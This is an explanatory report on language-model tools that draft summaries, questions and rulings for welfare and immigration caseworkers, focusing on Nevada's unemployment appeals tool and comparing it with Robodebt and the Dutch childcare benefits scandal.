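# Language model assistants that draft casework decisions in welfare and immigration agencies

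## How claims are decided and what language models draft

Welfare and immigration agencies decide whether a worker who lost a job gets unemployment pay, whether a household gets food assistance, and whether someone who fears persecution may stay in the country. For each claim, an official compares the evidence in the file with the rules and writes down a decision. In the last few years, some agencies have begun to give these officials language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in response to text. Officials use them to search policy, summarise interviews, write questions to applicants and, in a few places, draft the decision itself.

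A caseworker is anyone who decides claims, including adjudicators, appeals referees, asylum decision-makers and visa officers. An applicant is the person whose claim the caseworker decides. A draft is any text a model writes for a caseworker to use in a decision, from a short summary to a full ruling.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) that US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. The Stanford team worked with Colorado's unemployment records from January 2022 onwards, which held more than 3.3 million issues about how a job ended, with over 486 million pieces of fact-finding, such as a question and its answer.

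### One claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker quits because the brakes on his forklift keep failing, then claims unemployment insurance, the US programme for people who lose work through no fault of their own. Magesh and colleagues describe the procedure for such claims, as do Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation as Due Process*.

The worker files a claim with the state agency, explaining how and why the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who can give a different account, such as that the worker quit without a reason. If the accounts conflict, the caseworker starts fact-finding. She sends written questions to the worker, the employer or both and waits for answers, which can take weeks. In Colorado, the Stanford team watched caseworkers search their own spreadsheets of old questions, paste one into the case system and edit it to fit.

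Once the adjudicator has the answers, she reviews the evidence and applies the rules. The claimant must have earned enough in the relevant period and left his job through no fault of his own. If he quit, he must have had a reason that the law accepts. Finding the right rule takes work, because the part of Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words. The adjudicator then issues a determination with written reasons. Either side can appeal, and an administrative law judge (in Nevada, an appeals referee) then holds a hearing and issues a new decision.

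An applicant who wants to challenge a decision may have only the written reasons to argue against. California counties must send a notice explaining the legal basis for any approval, denial, reduction or termination of food assistance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes that notice as often the only publicly visible justification for how a county applied the rules.

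Claims for food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) follow much the same process, but also require an interview. Asylum claims depend on a longer interview. In the UK, the transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The UK caseworker also has to compare the applicant's account with official notes on conditions in the country concerned.

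### Where a model can enter

A model can assist with five parts of a case, listed here from least to most influence over the result: policy search, summary, questions to the applicant, written reasons and proposed outcome. A search tool finds and condenses the relevant rule or country note, and the caseworker does everything else. A summary affects what the caseworker takes from the evidence. Drafted questions affect what evidence is collected. If nobody asks a warehouse worker whether he reported faulty brakes, for example, the file may never contain the answer. The model can also draft the argument for a decision or propose the decision itself.

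This order is approximate. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reported on a legal opinion about the UK's search and summary tools. According to the opinion, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and so filter what the caseworker sees. The concern is valid, because a summary that omits the forklift brakes can cause the claim to fail just as a bad ruling can.

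The best-documented cases differ in what the model produces:

- Nevada, unemployment appeals: a proposed outcome (approve, deny or modify) with the analysis behind it, as Gizmodo reported in *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.
- Colorado, unemployment claims: topics to follow up, and draft questions to the applicant and the employer.
- Los Angeles, benefits advice: suggested answers to questions about benefit rules, which is closest to policy search; these caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims.
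- United Kingdom, asylum: interview summaries and policy search.
- Canada, residence: written reasons, in a refusal that cited invented job duties.
- Australia and the Netherlands: none of the five, because Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved older kinds of automation.

### How a model turns a file into a draft

The software first combines the case documents and an instruction, such as to summarise the interview under certain headings, into one long text. The model then uses patterns from its training text to calculate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It adds one and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the draft is complete. The case file strongly influences this calculation, so drafts are usually about the right person and dispute. But the basic procedure does not include checking the draft's sentences against the file.

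A draft can contain a fabrication, commonly called a hallucination, which is a statement that the case file does not support. Refusal letters normally mention dates, employers and duties, and when the file lacks these details, the model may make up plausible ones. A draft can also omit a relevant fact that is in the file. Any summary leaves out most of its source, and the one sentence that matters may be on page 41 of a transcript. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications because a caseworker can look for a suspicious statement in the file, but can find a missing fact only by reading the file herself. In the UK pilot, specialists judged 9% of the interview summaries inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them before any caseworker used them.

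A model may cite the wrong rule because its training text contains laws from many states, including superseded versions from many years, often in nearly identical wording.

Some errors arise before drafting begins. Nevada holds its appeal hearings over Zoom and feeds the transcripts to the model, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), so a mistake in the transcript can pass into the draft. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of misinterpretation.

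The usual remedy for wrong rules is retrieval, which gives the model selected documents to work from. The agency puts its manuals, policy notes or past decisions into a searchable collection. When a caseworker asks a question or opens a case, a search program picks the passages that match best and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to rely on them. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) describes Nevada's tool as a system of this type that draws on the agency's own database. Retrieval also lets the caseworker check the passage if the tool displays it.

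It also moves part of the problem into the search. *Retrieval Challenges in Low-Resource Public Service Information* (2026) reports a test of an assistant for finding food pantries, in which two models answered 23 and 26 of 50 simulated queries correctly. The models were small or old (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo), so their scores don't show how well current systems would do. The search returned pantries in the wrong area, and the assistant failed to ask for a missing location and mishandled conditions such as an ID requirement. A caseworker's search tool could fail in similar ways, for example by fetching last year's income limit or a rule without its exception.

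Current models still make mistakes on this material. The best model scored 76.93% in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests the guidance models give to people seeking SNAP benefits. The score therefore does not apply directly to drafts in a case file.

### Reading a wrong draft

The warehouse worker told the agency that he had reported the brakes to his supervisor twice before he quit. Suppose the model's summary states that he quit because he was generally dissatisfied and that he never raised the matter. The caseworker has a dozen more files that day and reads the summary first. When she reaches his own statement, she takes the line about the brakes for a grumble, because the summary has already led her to think of him as fed up. This is anchoring, the influence of a first answer or draft on a person's later judgment.

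Or suppose she does notice the two reports and sees that they contradict the summary, but denies the claim anyway because she assumes the software picked up something she missed. That would be automation bias, which means following a machine's output when one's own knowledge or the evidence should have led to another answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues found in *LLMs in social services* (2026) that wrong chatbot suggestions made Los Angeles caseworkers less accurate.

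The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting or ignoring correct machine output, and it also harms applicants. If the caseworker stops trusting the model's summaries after an appeal overturns her denial, she may ignore a correct one that points to a payslip she had overlooked.

Agencies usually answer these worries with a human in the loop, a rule that a person must review or approve machine output before it takes effect. The Home Office uses the phrase to mean that caseworkers cannot decide a claim with the tool alone. Its minister Alex Norris (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Asylum*, added that they must read all the evidence before deciding. The caseworker in the example reviewed the summary and signed the decision herself, so there was a human in the loop. But the warehouse worker needed a high catch rate (the share of errors in drafts that the reviewing caseworker finds and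 corrects), which a rule about who signs does not guarantee.

### Error and delay without AI

Caseworkers make many mistakes without help from a language model. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, citing *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a page from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme. The measure on that page is broader than their wording suggests.

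The "44%" is the case and procedural error rate for SNAP, the US food assistance program. State reviewers check a monthly sample of cases in which the state denied, suspended or terminated benefits, and federal reviewers check part of that sample again. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice to the household was unclear or late, or the state mishandled a step such as the request for documents. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) gives a national rate of 44.12% for fiscal 2022 and 44.52% for fiscal 2023, so the "44%" could come from either year.

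For fiscal 2023 the agency also published the components of the headline rate. Reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases. That is a serious error rate, but well over half of the cases counted in the headline rate involved no finding of a wrong decision. Ho and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Colorado study, describe the same statistic more carefully, as denials handled improperly or without adequate notice.

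The national rate for fiscal 2024 was 43.81%. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists state rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a state's caseworkers judge eligibility badly, because one badly worded template letter could cause errors in a large share of its denials.

The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that the measure also misses applicants who cannot reach a caseworker for the compulsory interview, because they count as properly denied. This may be a large group. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* cites research in which one in three applicants failed because they did not complete the process, not because they were ineligible. For the benefits that states do pay, USDA (2026) put the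 payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together, at 10.62% in fiscal 2025.

Unemployment insurance has its own audit, described by Ho and colleagues. Each quarter the Department of Labor samples 60 to 100 determinations per state and scores each out of 100, taking off points for inadequate fact-finding, misapplied law and poor written reasons. At least 75% of a state's determinations must score 95 or higher. Between 2010 and 2019 states met that 75% threshold only 52% of the time.

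Delay is easier to measure. Before the pandemic, about 90% of first unemployment payments went out within three weeks. The share then fell to nearly 50% and did not get back above 80% until 2023. States must deliver SNAP benefits within 30 days, but in 2023 twenty states met this deadline less than 80% of the time, and Alaska met it 39% of the time. In the UK, asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*.

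### Why backlogs make agencies want these tools

Hiring more caseworkers is a slow way to clear a backlog. Formal training in unemployment agencies takes six to eight weeks, and many recruits need far longer to become competent. Experienced staff have to stop deciding claims to teach them. After California hired extra people early in the pandemic, its agency took two to five times as long to complete certain tasks. Federal funding for administration depends on the number of claims, so agencies entered the pandemic with budgets set when claims were low, then received 11 to 33 times the usual volume. Minnesota calculated that it would need about 4,000 staff, but it had 1,500 and called the target impractical.

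SNAP agencies now also have a financial reason to use such tools. From 2027, states will have to pay up to 15% of benefit costs, depending on their payment error rates, according to FRAC. In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America announced that it was developing tools for SNAP caseworkers with the AI company Anthropic, as GovExec reported in *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). Because the new charge depends on errors in benefits paid, wrongful denials do not raise it, and states have less reason to check whether a tool produces them.

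Nevada had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals outstanding when it turned to Google four years after the pandemic began, and about 1,500 of them were from the pandemic itself, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. State officials expected the time needed to write a determination to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases.

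The Home Office's estimate is more modest. It estimates that the summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per asylum case when reviewing interview transcripts, which Norris says they must still read in full. The summary may make a full reading quicker, and some users said it helped them orient themselves in a case. Some may instead have been reading less of the transcripts.

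## Two earlier failures: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared two sets of income figures and billed people for the apparent difference. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to flag childcare allowance applications that looked risky. Neither system used a language model.

The Australian government took caseworkers out of most of the Robodebt process, whereas Dutch caseworkers kept reviewing files throughout. Critics of AI in welfare offices often cite both cases as proof that a human must stay involved, but Robodebt supports that claim much better than the Dutch case does.

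### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office had its own figures from employers, but as totals for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out how Robodebt combined the two:

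1. Take the person's employment income for the whole tax year from the tax office.
2. Divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. For each fortnight on benefits, compare this average with the earnings that the person reported, and treat any excess as undeclared income.
4. Invite the person to prove otherwise.
5. If she fails, demand back the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

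Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total, and then her contract ends. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them, so she owes the government nothing.

Averaging gives A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. She reported zero for those, so the system counts 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000 as undeclared income. She earned that money before she claimed any benefits.

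The size of the false debt depends on the income test. The real test had more steps, but suppose she received A$550 a fortnight, could earn A$100 without losing any of it, and lost 50 cents for each dollar she earned above that. An income of A$1,000 would cut her benefit by 0.5 × A$900 = A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would bring it to A$6,435.

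The division is correct, so checking the sums would not have helped her. The mistake is assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. This assumption also tends to disadvantage recipients, because people claim benefits when they have little or no work, and an annual average moves income from their good months into their bad ones. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he warned in 2017 about averaging and thought at the time that the government could not possibly be doing it.

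### Removing the manual check

Before Robodebt, a gap between the two income figures was only a reason to investigate. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces a description of the old procedure from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If neither could explain the gap, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information.

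Officers sometimes averaged income too, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the inquiry's report as quoted in LSJ, an Australian law journal. They had other information suggesting the average would be reliable. The new scheme was meant for more than 850,000 cases, which officers would have needed over 40 years to review at the old pace.

Robodebt shifted the officers' work to recipients. According to the inquiry's account, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, recipients were given a gross income figure and a period that might not match the weeks they had worked. Unless they supplied details to contradict this information, they faced a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty.

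Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. Unlike recipients, the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers.

### The warnings about Robodebt

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

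By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. The corruption investigators found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed. The inquiry had made matters worse, because the department could now cite an outside check.

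Some recipients appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income alone did not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The department did not appeal these rulings, but it applied each one only to the recipient who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not easily find out that the argument had worked.

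A Federal Court case brought this to an end. Deanna Amato sued after the government took her tax refund to pay an averaged debt. In September 2019, while her case was pending, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government conceded that it had lacked a valid basis for her debt, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone.

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method got into a government scheme, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme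 had failed the public.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government has since cancelled the debts based on averaged income and refunded what people had paid. A first class action added A$112 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some recipients went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

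Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the new compensation payments to Robodebt victims from income tests. The payments are due before the end of the year and will be tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Individual officials have faced few consequences in comparison. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The corruption investigation ended in March 2026 and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because a criminal court could not have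 used some of their key admissions.

### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents who work or study can get an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of income and hours, and settles the account after the year ends. In 2013 a scandal over allowances claimed by organised fraudsters led politicians to demand a crackdown.

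Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk-classification model that the Dutch benefits office used from 2013. From past applications, the model learned which characteristics tended to go with errors or fraud. It gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and those with the highest scores went to a caseworker. The model produced only the score, without proposing a decision or identifying anything wrong with the form.

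One characteristic was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents without Dutch citizenship could get the allowance if they lived in the country lawfully, and the office could check their residence status directly.

The authority also found that the office had kept records of second nationalities it no longer needed. In 2018 the office still held them for about 1.4 million people. Staff also used nationality outside the model. In one case that Amnesty describes, suspicions about a group of Ghanaian nationals led staff to look up all of the roughly 6,000 applicants with that nationality.

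Amnesty also warned that this kind of model can create a feedback loop. Caseworkers find errors only in the files they open. If the model selects more files from foreign parents, caseworkers will find more errors among them, and those results can then influence later scores.

The caseworker had to review each flagged file by hand, so there was a human in the loop, but according to Amnesty she received no information about why the score was high. If she found a missing signature, she could not tell whether the score reflected the signature, the parent's citizenship or something else. Knowing only that the file had a high risk score probably made an ordinary mistake look like a sign of fraud. Without the reasons for each score, she also could not see that the model was treating foreign parents differently.

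The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters that named more than 270,000 people.

### The all-or-nothing rule

A flag alone did not ruin anyone. Parents lost their savings because of what the benefits office did when it found a mistake.

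Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, and a mother receives an allowance of €9,000 and must pay the remaining €1,000 herself. When the office asks for proof, she can document only €700 of her share, so she has proved 97% of the costs. A proportional rule would reduce her allowance by 3%, and she would repay €270. In such cases, the office instead decided that the parent had no right to any allowance for that year and demanded all of it back, which here would be €9,000. Several such years could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. The office then refused many parents an affordable payment plan, saying they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

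Officials believed that the law required full repayment, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed. In October 2019 its judges reversed their position and held that the office could reduce the allowance in proportion, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. The judges later acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Managers made things worse. Special fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of parents who used them, often without examining each family's case. Staff assumed that about 80% of the parents at a suspect agency were guilty. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits office and now the minister in charge of redress, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly in one of these investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors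 did not act on the memo.

A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month.

About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that all of them now have a decision. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average.

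Parents whose losses were greater can claim additional damages, but this process is slow. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reports just over 20,000 such claims by 1 June 2026, with about 26,000 expected. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. But the foundation that most parents choose to handle their claim completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

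Some families also lost custody of their children. The government had promised to reassess all the files on these removals but will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

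It is also unclear how many of the recognised parents were victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. In her letter she argues that the office's mailing records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. If so, those records cannot show how many of the parents were victims. She has also ruled out assessing the parents again.

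### What the software contributed

Imagining each scheme without its software helps separate the causes. An Australian official with a pocket calculator could have divided A$26,000 by 26 and produced the same false debt. Software let the government do this to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the old procedure had reached about 20,000 a year and included a conversation with each of them. The law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income, so it did not cause the false debts. Officials chose a method that broke the law, hid the legal advice and kept going after they lost appeals.

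Without the Dutch model, the benefits office would still have demanded €9,000 from a mother who could not prove €300. It would have demanded it from different people. The model influenced which parents came under scrutiny, and its use of citizenship was discrimination whatever happened to them afterwards. The size of the debts came from the repayment rule, and the fraud teams could reach parents without a risk score. Palmen's letter lists five signs that the office treated a parent with bias:

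- It stopped the allowance without an individual assessment.
- It asked for too many documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It did not ask for missing information.
- It refused or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

All five describe how the office handled a parent's case, and none requires an algorithm, though a risk score may have prompted some of this.

The two countries therefore needed different remedies. In Australia, a caseworker could have prevented the debt by phoning the woman in the example and asking when her contract had ended. In the Netherlands, telling the caseworker why the model had flagged a file would have exposed the use of citizenship and might have spared some parents an investigation. But to ask for €270 instead of €9,000, the caseworker would have needed a different rule or permission to depart from the existing one.

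### How far the comparison with AI drafts goes

Agencies that use drafting tools say that a caseworker still makes the decision, but the process resembles Robodebt more closely if a ruling takes five minutes, as Nevada's officials hoped for some appeals. In that time, a referee can check that a draft makes sense but can hardly go through a hearing transcript. This is like checking that Robodebt's division was correct without checking what the recipient actually earned in each fortnight. The applicant then has to discover any error and appeal, much as Australian recipients had to find their own payslips.

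The Dutch case is closer than Robodebt to the use of language model assistants because people remained involved in the decisions. It shows that a reviewer needs reasons she can test and the power to reach a different result. A language model appears to meet the first need better than a risk score does. If a draft states that a worker never complained about his brakes, the caseworker can check the file for a complaint, whereas a score of 0.9 gives her nothing to look up. But the reasons in a draft may not reflect what led the model to its proposed outcome, and a fluent explanation can persuade a caseworker who would have been wary of a number alone.

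A caseworker's power to disagree with a draft depends on the agency. Caseworkers who use the current tools are formally allowed to reject drafts, but a manager could undermine that by setting targets that leave no time for it, or by requiring a written justification only from those who depart from the draft.

Language models can also make different errors in different cases, whereas Robodebt applied one formula to everyone. A lawyer could therefore show that the scheme was unlawful without examining individual files, and the concession in Amato's case undermined every debt based on an average alone. A language model may invent a date in one case, omit a payslip in the next and handle the third correctly, so a successful appeal against one draft reveals little about the others. Some errors could still repeat across many cases, for example if the model keeps retrieving an outdated rule, but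 an agency has to test many drafts to find out.

The Dutch model helped decide whom to investigate, whereas the tools in Nevada, Colorado and the UK work on claims and appeals that someone has to decide anyway. These tools therefore do not single people out for suspicion.

Both older systems also flagged only reasons to doubt people. Robodebt cut the step in which the government gathered evidence that might clear the recipient. A drafting tool can be built to support that step. Colorado's, for example, suggests questions for the applicant and the employer.

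## Nevada: AI-drafted rulings in unemployment appeals

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals drafts more of the decision than the tools in Colorado, Los Angeles or the UK. After an appeal hearing, it proposes approving, denying or modifying the claim and drafts the ruling. The appeals referee then signs or changes it. The state's employment department runs the tool on Google's cloud service.

### An appeal with and without the tool

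The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the old procedure, in which a referee holds a hearing where all sides present evidence and testimony, and then has 30 days to issue a written decision. Carl Stanfield, the department's IT chief, told Route Fifty that a hearing can last up to five hours. Afterwards the referee reviews the record, finds the law that applies and writes the decision from scratch. Stanfield said the writing takes about 15 minutes in a very simple case and up to a day in one with several witnesses and many documents. In 2024 he told The Nevada Independent that reviewing a hearing and writing the decision took three hours on average.

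With the tool, an appeal goes like this:

1. The referee holds the hearing over Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. The tool takes in the transcript and the documents in the case.
3. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeal decisions for passages that bear on the dispute.
4. It proposes an outcome and drafts the ruling, with the analysis behind it.
5. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs or revises it.

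Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told Gizmodo that the department also investigates the discrepancy if the referee disagrees with the proposed outcome. Stanfield said that once the tool was live, a committee would meet every quarter to look for fabrications and bias.

The best safeguard in this design is that the referee was at the hearing. If the warehouse worker testified that he had reported the brakes twice, a referee who heard him is likely to notice a draft that says he never did. Dutch caseworkers who received a risk score with a file had no comparable safeguard. But the referee may review the draft days later, after several other hearings, and she is less likely to remember the fourteenth document than what a witness told her.

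Past decisions in the database can help the tool follow the department's usual reading of a rule. But if a referee once misread the rule and nobody challenged it, the tool can repeat the mistake in new rulings.

### From a sales call to live use

The project began with a Google sales call in 2023, and the department ran dozens of tests before the state signed any agreement. Sewell told Gizmodo that Google had created "a solid product". In August 2024 the Board of Examiners (the governor, attorney general and secretary of state) approved the contract.

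The contract summary in the Nevada Board of Examiners' *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024) gives a maximum price of $1,025,750, all from federal funds, and an end date of 1 July 2025. The price equals four quarterly payments for development and support. The department bought the service through a reseller, Carahsoft, under an existing statewide contract, and did not ask other companies for quotes. It said it made the purchase because of the appeals backlog and a shortage of staff to work through it.

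In September 2024 the department expected to launch within several months. The later timeline is confusing because officials spoke of the tool as a success long before it launched. In May 2025 Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees were using it, and the state estimated that it had made the process four times faster. *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a 2025 state technology award, reports a cut in turnaround time of "up to 75%", which is equivalent to a fourfold increase in speed.

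Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", according to a Nevada Independent story that AP carried on 10 March (AP 2026). The tool's disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, and Sewell admitted that getting correct rulings from it was taking much longer than the department had expected. By then the total cost had risen to $2.6 million, of which the department had spent about $1.1 million.

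The 2025 statements and the 2026 report cannot both describe routine use. The 2025 figures most likely came from tests or a small trial, in which case it would be misleading to quote them as results from real appeals.

The department cleared most of its appeals backlog before the Google contract could have had any effect. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting in 2023, and by September 2024, a month after the board approved the contract, Sewell put the number below 5,000. Route Fifty's article credits the Google project for the department having "pretty much caught up" by May 2025, but the timing shows that the tool was not the main reason.

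The tool now appears to be in live use. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (September 2026) says the department "began using" the technology for appeals, but gives no start date, number of rulings or results. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. So there is no public basis yet for judging the tool's accuracy on real appeals.

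### What the five minutes leave out

Officials have used "five minutes" to mean different things. In June 2024 it was the time the tool needed to issue a ruling. In May 2025 Stanfield used it for the whole job, counting two minutes for the draft and three to five for the referee's check. By March 2026 a spokesperson said the draft would take five minutes and the referee's review would add 10 to 30.

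A referee can check far more in 30 minutes than in three minutes. If people speak at 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a 45,000-word transcript, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. In 30 minutes, a referee can look up the most important passages and check the statute, but three minutes leaves time for little more than reading the draft.

The longer review also removes the time saving in the easiest cases. According to the March 2026 report, a ruling without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. A 10-minute review saves no time if the referee could have written the ruling in 10 minutes, while a 30-minute review saves two and a half hours on a ruling that would have taken three.

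Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, told Gizmodo that the department would get its time savings only if the review was very cursory. This slightly overstates the problem, because a referee who rereads the whole record still doesn't have to write the ruling. If, for example, two of the three hours go to reading and one to writing, a careful review would save up to an hour. To save two and a half hours, the referee would have to read less than before, and the department has not explained why that would be safe.

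The time saved per appeal also determines whether the tool pays for itself. If a referee's hour costs the state $60 (an assumed figure) and the tool saves one hour per appeal, Nevada needs about 43,000 appeals to recover $2.6 million. That is more than the entire 2023 backlog. If the tool saves two and a half hours per appeal, Nevada needs about 17,000.

### The errors in testing

In some tests on old appeals, the tool referred to the wrong Nevada law. In others, it failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell says the department has fixed both problems.

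A referee can catch a wrong law more easily than a missed document, because the draft names the statute and she can look it up. Nothing in the draft shows that the tool failed to read a document. Suppose the employer's maintenance log records the warehouse worker's two complaints about the brakes, and the tool misses the log. The draft may cite the right statute, summarise the testimony fairly and still find that he had no good reason to quit.

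Engineers can confirm part of the fix automatically by comparing the documents in the case with those that reached the model. It is harder to show that the model used them properly, because a log can be in the input and have no effect on the ruling.

### What a 90% success rate means

The contract with Google required the tool to produce decisions that state workers judged correct 90% of the time, according to The Nevada Independent. The state wants the true accuracy to be a bit higher.

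This measures agreement with state workers, who make mistakes too. Take 100 appeals in which the only question is whether to approve or deny. Suppose that the workers would get 90 of them right, and that they agree with the tool in 90. There are two extreme possibilities:

- The 10 disagreements are exactly the 10 appeals that the workers got wrong. The tool was then right all 100 times.
- The workers were right in all 10 disagreements. The tool was then wrong in those 10, and also in the 10 where the workers shared its mistake. It was right only 80 times.

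A tool with a 90% agreement rate could therefore be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. Its accuracy could be nearer the lower end if workers read the tool's ruling before making up their own minds, because anchoring will lead some of them to agree with wrong rulings. The department could avoid this by having workers decide each test case before seeing the tool's ruling.

An average can also hide poor results in difficult cases. If 80 of 100 appeals are simple and the tool gets 95% of those right, it can get 70% of the other 20 right and still reach 90% overall. The backlog gave the department a reason to want help with long, complicated appeals, where it also hopes to save the most time.

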